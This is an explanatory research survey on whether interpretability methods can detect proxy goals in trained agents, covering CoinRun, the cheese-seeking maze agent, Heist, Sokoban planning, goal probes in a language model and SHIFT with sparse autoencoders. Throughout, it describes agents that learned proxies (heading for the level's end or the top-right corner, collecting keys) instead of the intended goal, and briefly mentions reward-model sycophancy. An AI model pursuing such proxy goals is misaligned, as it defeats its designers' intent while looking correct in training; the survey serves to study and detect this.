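The designer of CoinRun would want the last row, because only the coin brings reward. Suppose a fraction p of frames show both objects and a fraction q show the coin alone. With squared error, the best weights are unique only if the determinant p(p + q) − p² = pq is above zero. If q = 0, no number of ordinary levels can determine the weights. If q is above zero, training eventually determines them, though learning is slow when coin-only frames are rare. Coin-only frames come from what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels.

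In this additive example, the attributions would at least match the weights. That changes if the network combines the two objects. Suppose it adds 2cw, so that a coin counts only when seen with a wall. Integrated gradients follow the path c = w = α from zero to one. The derivative with respect to c is 2α, which averages 1 along the path, so the coin and the wall each get an attribution of 1. An additive network with weights 1 and 1 gets the same attributions, even though a coin on its own adds 1% in that network and nothing in the network that adds 2cw. An inspector who saw only training levels could not tell the two networks apart.

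The real agent is more complex, but the example shows how a coin can have positive attribution in training and none when it moves.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the output and its baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user who sees only these attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a feature near a given input.

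The attributions depend on how the function changes all the way from the baseline to the input, while the user wants to know how it changes near the input. For example, take a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 1. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = min(2x, 1) both rise from 0 to 1, so x gets an attribution of 1 in each. But at x = 1, a small change in x affects f and not g.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in a class, and attributions may be more reliable for a network produced by ordinary training. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the feature changed. The comparison of 950 images with and without a coin used much the same method. It tests the effect of coins directly, but someone has to think of testing for coins first.

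### When the policy and the value function disagree

Even a perfect account of the value function may not describe the agent's behaviour. In the training method used here, the value function (the "critic") helps judge which actions turned out well, and the policy (the "actor") learns from those judgements. But the agent does not use the value estimate when it chooses an action, so the policy and the value function can diverge.

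The agent's policy diverged from its value estimate in this way at the permeable wall. The estimate peaked at the wall, so a policy that agreed with it would have stopped there or turned back after passing through, but the agent kept going. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the value function were correct. A designer who inspected only this agent's value estimate might suspect that it was seeking the wall and overlook its simpler habit of moving right.

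In Hilton's network, the policy and the value function share every layer except the last, so they can differ only in how they weight the same final features. Other agents use a separate network for each. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures what each network encodes when they are separate. Its example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part. Its future reward also depends on how many parts are left, which the policy can ignore.

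In agents trained on Procgen games with separate actor and critic networks, the critic's representation carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared representation did, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's representation carried 23% more information about the action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less. Both carried more information about future reward. Value attribution in a pilot with separate networks may therefore highlight details of memorized levels that the policy hardly uses. Integrated gradients work on any output, so a designer can also apply them to the policy's action scores.

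### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found nearly all the interpretable features in the layer that detects objects, and the CoinRun generator randomizes the arrangement of objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorized colour combinations that identify them. Its rules are few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

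This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that humans can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if training was varied enough at that level. Without diversity, a network can do well by memorizing, and memorized features rarely make sense to a human. A feature must also matter for the task, so the researchers expected diversity to produce understandable features very often in practice, but not always.

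To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, two agents for each number, and extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers then rated the features without being shown how many levels the agent had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. Background objects, for example, should have no effect. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, over both researchers.

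| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training scores alone would not have distinguished them. Interpretability and performance on new levels both rose with more training levels, but they did not always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret. Most of the improvement in interpretability ratings came between 1,000 and 30,000 levels.

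The ratings are also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess that an agent had seen few levels because its value estimate rose so smoothly. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues described the data as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". They had tried adding visual variety, but this failed to make feature visualization work, so they thought diversity might have to be judged against what the task requires.

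All of these levels had the coin at the far right, so adding levels varied the platforms and obstacles but never separated the coin from the end of the level. Good ratings therefore do not rule out a proxy. The published model had readable features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, and it still ignored the coin when it was moved.

### Later evidence on diversity

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the experiment with different numbers of CoinRun levels. The closest later evidence comes from much simpler networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then reconstruct the list. Each number stood for a feature that had a 0.1% chance of being present in any example.

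With few training examples, the networks stored whole examples. Plotting the two compressed numbers for each example gave the corners of a regular polygon, while plotting the individual features gave a jumble. With many examples, the networks stored five of the features, arranged as a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. With an intermediate number, the arrangement was messy and the error on new data was highest. This fits the idea that a network trained on too little data is hard to interpret in terms of general features because it has not learned them. Henighan and colleagues call the work very preliminary and leave open whether it applies to real models.

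Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main result and then asked how much data a network needs to learn general features. The original team suggested that a network might need to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell it apart from the others. In Jermyn's tests, networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared about ten times, even when he made features much rarer or more common. The pattern was less clear in networks that compressed the list into more than two numbers.

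The features in these experiments occurred independently, so a feature that appeared more often also appeared in new combinations with other features. In CoinRun, however, an agent can see the coin 100,000 times without ever seeing it away from the end of the level.

### What this implies for reading a pilot

If the diversity hypothesis is right, a pilot should be hardest to interpret on factors that did not vary in its training levels. This is an inference from the evidence above, and none of these studies tested it directly. A network is unlikely to learn separate features for things that always occur together, and attributions from ordinary levels cannot show how it would respond if they were separated. A proxy is also most likely to be among these factors, because training never penalized the agent for relying on them. The clearest features in a pilot may therefore concern objects whose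 placement the designer had already randomized.

Finding the proxy in CoinRun after the fact is also easier than predicting it. *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, includes building on Hilton and colleagues' techniques to predict the agent's misgeneralization.

Work on classifiers suggests that a proxy nobody suspects is hard to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial shortcuts in datasets and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: attribution, measures of how much a model uses a given concept, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced it. None was effective when the user did not know the shortcut, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution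 methods also pointed to shortcuts in models that did not use them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on a common scale. Both studies compare explanations of models that rely on a shortcut with explanations of models that do not. A designer with a single pilot has no shortcut-free model to compare it with, and would need to know which factor to vary to train one.

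## Finding where a maze agent represents its target

Attribution explains a network's output, but in CoinRun the output being explained, the value estimate, poorly predicted where the agent would go. Another approach is to find where in the network an agent represents its target, change the activations there, and see whether the agent heads somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese.

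The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5x5 area of each maze.

### When the agent reaches the cheese

When the cheese is outside the training area, the agent sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top right corner, and occasionally ends up at neither. To find out why, Mini and colleagues studied mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training area, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing that it would reach the cheese would be right that often.

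A statistical model based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes held back for testing, which removes about 38% of the errors made by always guessing "yes". The distances were:

- from the cheese to the top right square, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others left accuracy at about 82%. The team's original post on the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows the effect in two mazes. The mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but won't go even two for cheese farther from the corner in the other.

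The influence of straight-line distance is odd, because the behavior of an agent that only maximized discounted reward would depend on the number of steps instead. But the distances are strongly correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Mini and colleagues chose these three distances from a larger set because each one's effect kept the same direction whichever other distances they included. They were confident that the number of steps influenced the agent and more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square. Their caution seems right, because this distance had little or no effect on several of the agents trained with other cheese areas.

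All of this came from watching the agent in mazes with the cheese moved. On its training mazes, it reliably found the cheese.

### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16x16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese was and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

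To test whether the agent used these channels, they used a method called resampling. They ran the network on a second maze, recorded the 11 channels' activations, and copied them into the network while it processed the first maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the agent's behavior should stay the same when the second maze has different walls but cheese in the same place, and the agent should act as if the cheese had moved when the second maze has cheese elsewhere.

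Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

These figures count any change of action, including changes that do not take the agent towards the new location. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, replaced some of a robot policy's internal representations with those from a run under a different instruction. This changed the robot's actions but did not establish that it now pursued the other instruction's goal. In the maze, the evidence on whether the agent moved towards the new location comes from individual examples. The agent went to the substituted location when that was near the corner, but when the location was in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

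The 11% also suggests that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location. In a smaller test on 30 mazes, the researchers measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares, and repeated the test with 11 randomly chosen channels:

| Average change in action probabilities (%) | Cheese in the same place | Cheese at a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
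| 11 other channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing these channels disturbed the agent more than replacing the others did, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers thought they might have picked channels with unusually large effects of any kind. They also noted that an average over all squares can hide a large change at an important square.

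### Redirecting the agent with one activation

The researchers ran a more direct test by writing a false location into the network. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 in that layer alone. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets in the upper right. In comments on the original post, the team guessed that edits to about 11 activations would succeed about half the time for targets in the top left of the largest mazes and about 14% of the time for targets in the bottom right.

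To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed a score that did not automatically fall as paths got longer. Each maze has exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path takes t steps and the agent gives the correct action at step i a probability pᵢ, the score is the geometric mean:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243 and the score is its cube root, about 0.62. If every step has a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8 for a path of any length.

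The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and targeted every open square in turn. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised it to 0.695. On a path of ten steps, that increase roughly doubles the chance of taking every step correctly, from 1.3% to 2.6%. Both chances are low because the measure allows no pauses or backward steps, so an agent can reach the target more often than this.

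The average also includes squares on the route to the corner, which the agent would tend to approach anyway. But the edits increased the score relative to the unedited agent at every distance from that route.

Placing actual cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. If the 11 channels were the network's only source of information about the cheese, a good edit should have worked about as well. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. The buzzsaw edits in CoinRun were incomplete in the same way.

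### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The researchers also changed the whole layer at once, using the difference between its activations in two runs of the network. For the "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, keeping the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it. If a layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). Subtracting this vector from activations of (2, 5) later in the maze would give (1, 4).

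At the starting square, this subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere the activations are different, so the same vector might not have worked there. But in tests on 100 mazes, subtracting it at every step greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's behaviour incoherent.

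Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. One explanation is that the vector encodes that there is cheese at a certain location. Subtracting it would remove that information, while adding it would only repeat information the network already has. In line with this, a vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same location. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though in a few the two changes led to different behavior.

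To make the "top-right vector", Turner, who supervised the project, opened a path to the maze's top-right corner, ran the network on the original and altered mazes, and took the difference. He did this because Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, had noticed that the agent was more attracted to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme corner. Adding the vector drew the agent to the corner, including in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although one from a small maze led the agent to the middle of a larger one. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined their effects.

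However, subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner had no explanation for this. As with the CoinRun edits, a failed removal does not show that the agent lacks the proxy. Researchers also had to suspect that the corner mattered before they could make the vector.

### Why a target representation does not identify the goal

If this agent had been the pilot, a designer who examined it on its training mazes could have found channels that tracked the cheese and redirected the agent by editing them. This evidence would have been correct, because the agent does use the cheese's location, but it would not have shown that the agent often goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The designer might naturally have concluded that the agent had learned the intended goal.

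*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up on the same network, traces the problem to later channels. It compares two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese goes up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to them, with high total activation when the agent should go up to reach the cheese.

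The author then collected 1,000 decision squares where this total was above 30 in mazes with cheese in the training area, and another 1,000 in mazes with cheese elsewhere.

| When channel 121 is high (%) | Agent goes up | Path to cheese goes up | Path to corner goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the training area | 99.7 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 95.1 | 39.1 | 60.9 |

In training mazes, a label such as "the cheese is up" would describe the channel almost perfectly. In other mazes, the channel more often pointed towards the corner, and the agent still followed the channel. A channel for "right" behaved nearly the same way. The author did not control for decision squares being closer to the cheese in the training mazes, which may explain part of the difference.

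To test whether the channel affected behaviour, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the agent upwards. It is weaker evidence that the channel represents the corner, because the agent rarely needed to go up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push could have helped.

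The author suggests that many channels each push for a particular action and that the last layers add up these pushes. Some push toward the cheese and others toward the corner, and the agent follows the stronger set. In training, both sets nearly always favor the same action, so they can be told apart only on levels where they favor different ones.

Saliency maps give a similarly incomplete picture. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze agent from the same family. When they removed the cheese from one maze, the agent still gave more than 80% probability to moving up. In another maze, where the route towards the corner went left, it gave 96% probability to moving left, which suggests that it was seeking the corner and not just moving up.

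In a third maze, the map showed strong activity near the cheese while the agent moved away from it towards the corner. Trim and Grayston considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese, but when they placed the agent there, it gave less than 10% probability to moving towards the cheese. These examples are single mazes, so they illustrate the gap between saliency and behaviour but don't show how common it is.

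Turner tried the cheese vector on the other 14 agents, and it worked, though not equally well, on all except the one trained with cheese always in the top right square. That agent never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove. Deleting the cheese from a training maze might have exposed its proxy, because the agent would presumably have taken the same route without the cheese. The same test would be less clear for the agent trained with cheese anywhere in the 5x5 area, which does respond to cheese.

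That agent also complicates the idea of a single proxy goal. After reaching the 5x5 area, it still has to find the cheese there to earn the reward. In the discussion of the original post, the team argued that the agent had therefore learned several goals, each active in certain situations. This fits shard theory, which holds that training produces a collection of such influences instead of a single objective. On this view, a designer should ask when each influence takes over, and the three-distance model is a rough attempt to answer that.

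### Belief or motivation

The team called the channel 55 circuits part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the comments on the original post, a reader asked why they didn't say the channel simply encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze, not its goal.

The team gave two answers. First, several channels encode the cheese's location, but each seems to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. Second, a motivation must ultimately consist of simple parts that are not themselves motivations. If a motivation to seek cheese is whatever part of the network draws the agent to a location that moves with the cheese, then a channel that sets this location is part of that motivation.

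The reader accepted that motivations have simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. Such an agent could make complicated plans, so changing its beliefs might affect its behavior unpredictably. The reader reserved the word "values" for parts of an agent, if there are any, that would allow reliable control. The team agreed about the difficulty but said they were mainly interested in how training shapes motivations.

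The experiments fit the belief reading of the cheese-tracking channels better. As with real cheese, a false cheese location near the corner attracts the agent, while one far away often does not. This suggests that the channels supply a location and that something else determines how much it matters. Adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, which also supports this reading, since a stronger motivation should have had some effect.

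The top-right vector is harder to classify. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But because it came from opening a path to the corner, it might instead represent that the corner is reachable.

A pilot agent could use a belief about the cheese's location to seek the cheese, avoid it, or work out where the corner is. To learn which, an inspector has to trace how the belief affects the agent's actions in levels where these uses would lead to different behavior.

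Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internals can settle such questions objectively. In their example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and anyone describing its goal can always add another condition. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits the agent.

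This is a reason not to expect inspection to produce one correct description of a goal. But a designer doesn't need one to decide whether to move the cheese during training. It is enough to know that the agent sometimes passes the cheese by on its way to the corner.

### An agent with several targets

The agent may have channels that track cheese because its maze is simple and has only one target. In Heist, another Procgen game, an agent may need a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a smaller network on this game and then placed the agent in a maze with all four objects and no locks. It could have gone straight to the gem, but 93% of the time it collected the blue key first, as the locks had required in training.

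The same channels responded to all four objects, but the strength of the response depended on the object. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. Activations tended to rise as the agent collected objects during a normal game, so adding a constant may have made the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. That would not explain why subtraction led to the red key.

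Searching this agent for a "blue key channel" would therefore have been misleading. The researchers understood the pattern by following activations through whole games, and would not have seen it in single frames.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An agent's plan can be more informative than its target's location, because it shows what the agent expects to do. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that had learned this game without a built-in model of how moves change the board.

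The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it. Both probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone, so the activations contained information that the agent had worked out. The predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths changed as the agent found obstacles, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering its internal plan.

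Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler representation in a Sokoban agent of the same design. Individual channels indicated moves in particular directions, so the researchers could read much of the plan without a probe. They classified 59 of the 96 channels they examined as path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differed in size, they also did this with 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

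Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using probes. For the agent's own movements, the success rate was 53.2% with channel edits and 20.7% with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore pick up spurious features of a network, much as an agent can pick up spurious features of its environment.

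The researchers also found that the path channels did not represent path length, even though the training reward penalized longer paths by subtracting 0.1 for each step. The network extended possible paths a few squares at a time and tended to choose the one that connected a box to a target first, which was usually the shortest. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

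Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal search. They also found a stand-in for path length by studying how the network chose between paths, and this result is more useful for pilot inspection. Finding it required a detailed analysis of a small network in a familiar game, though the main mechanisms also appeared in four separately trained networks.

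### Goal probes in a language-model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. A small neural network could classify each square as agent, goal, wall or open with about 70% accuracy from the model's activations before it began reasoning. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

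The researchers used these decoded maps to distinguish mistakes about the environment from failures to pursue the goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. But the model's moves matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the map was at best an approximate account of what guided them.

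The same model also responded to irrelevant keys. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. They discovered the model's response to keys by putting them into the grids. The map probe had no category for keys, so it could not have flagged one, however accurately it located the goal.

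It is also unclear whether the model used the information that the probes read. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activations with activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in one layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

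## Finding and removing spurious features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the categories in its training labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels, so in principle it could reveal a proxy that nobody had listed. It rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and a person then works out what each feature responds to. SHIFT, the best-known method for acting on such features, almost completely removed a text classifier's reliance on gender. However, its originator doubts that people discover proxies of this kind through interpretability.

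### Learning a dictionary of features

A network represents more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each neuron responds to several concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons. This makes single neurons hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is meant to give each concept its own direction.

It has two parts. An encoder turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list f of feature activations, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the two parts are

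f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be completely off for a given input. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, and b_E and b_D are learned constants. Training usually minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes the total amount of feature activation. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all its activations and double the length of its directions, which would reduce the second term without changing the reconstruction.

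Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder could rebuild x from 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total activation of 2.8, or from 2 of the third direction alone. The penalty is lower for the single feature, but it also reduces that feature's activation slightly below the 2 needed to rebuild x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the value of f that minimizes (2 − f)² + 0.1f is 1.95.

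Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, using about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had neurons. To label a feature, a person reads the passages where it is most active and looks at which words it makes the model more likely to produce. Crowdworkers rated how interpretable neurons and features were from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen sparse features 52.8. Among the 30 units with the greatest effect on a profession classifier, the averages were 36.0 for neurons and 81.5 for sparse features.

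One of those features responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband" and "née". Another responds to "nurse" and "RN". One of the neurons, by contrast, responds to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence that contains capital letters or numbers.

The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to merge two concepts that always occur together. Suppose a CoinRun agent represents the coin as (1, 0) and the end wall as (0, 1), and both appear in every frame from the end of a level. The activations are then (1, 1). Two separate features would have a total activation of 2, while one merged feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) would have only 1.41. An autoencoder trained on ordinary levels would therefore tend to merge the coin with the wall, and an inspector might label the result "coin". *Feature Hedging* (2025)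 identifies correlated features as a problem for narrow autoencoders, meaning those with relatively few features. In this example, a wider autoencoder would not help, because the merged feature would still have the lower total activation.

### How SHIFT ranks and removes features

SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, starts with a trained classifier and looks for the features that its answers depend on. Let m be the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a higher m means a worse answer. The effect of removing a feature with activation a is

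IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

where do(a = 0) means running the network with that feature forced to zero. A positive effect means the feature was helping. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from the gradient:

ÎE = −a · ∂m/∂a

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, its estimated effect is 0.6. Removing it should reduce the probability of the correct label to e^(−0.6), or about 55%, of its previous value.

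This estimate understates some effects in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore average the gradient over ten points between zero and the current activation, which is integrated gradients again. They add up each feature's effects over all positions in a text, average these sums over texts, and keep the features whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

A person then examines each remaining feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant ones to zero. The researchers can then retrain the classifier on the original data while keeping those features at zero.

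A person must judge which features are irrelevant using knowledge that isn't in the training data, much as a designer would when inspecting a pilot agent. The method can remove only what the autoencoder has captured, because the difference between x and its reconstruction goes back into the network unchanged, along with any part of the proxy it contains.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On the test set, a classifier that relied only on gender would be 50% accurate for profession and 100% accurate for gender, while an ideal classifier would be 100% accurate for profession and 50% accurate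 for gender.

They used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a larger open-weight model from Google for which sparse autoencoders were already available. For each model, they averaged one layer's activations over the whole biography and trained a linear classifier on the result. For Gemma, they chose the layer whose classifier generalized worst, to leave the most room for improvement.

The ranking left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers removed those they judged irrelevant to profession, 55 for Pythia and 43 for Gemma. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

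| Accuracy (%) | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
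| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After SHIFT, the classifiers' answers were almost unrelated to gender. In Gemma, the ablation also removed information the classifier needed to identify professions, but retraining on the same biased biographies restored its accuracy without bringing the bias back. The retrained classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, though Pythia's remained slightly less accurate on its worst group.

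Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Selecting features by human judgement worked about as well as selecting them automatically with access to the balanced labels. Even the automatic method worked poorly when it selected neurons instead of features, because the neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped to detect profession.

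The concept bottleneck instead describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 words about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. For Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT that skips retraining, and it needed no sparse autoencoder. A designer who can list every relevant feature may not need to search for spurious ones, but such a list is harder to write for an agent that has to dodge monsters than for a classifier with two labels.

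### Pronouns and the question of discovery

Many features in the Pythia classifier simply detected gendered pronouns or names. Critics have argued that this makes Bias in Bios too easy a test of whether sparse autoencoders are useful.

Ten of the 55 features that SHIFT removed from Pythia came from the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined information from different words. When the critics removed only these ten, the classifier got 85.6% of professions right overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. Removing either set produced most of the average gain, but removing the ten embedding features helped the worst group more.

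The critics then dropped the autoencoder, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training texts, and trained a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia. It got 93.7% of professions right overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The same deletion gave only 86.5% at the later layer Marks and colleagues used. With another model, the critics reached 92.7% using only the embeddings, so the classifier hardly needed a language model.

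They want SHIFT tested on tasks that a word filter could not do, such as separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model. They do not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

In an online discussion of sparse autoencoders, Marks accepted that the deletion result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He was "not sure" that interpretability is useful for discovering a spurious correlation, but he was impressed that SHIFT could remove a known one without any labelled data in which gender did not predict profession.

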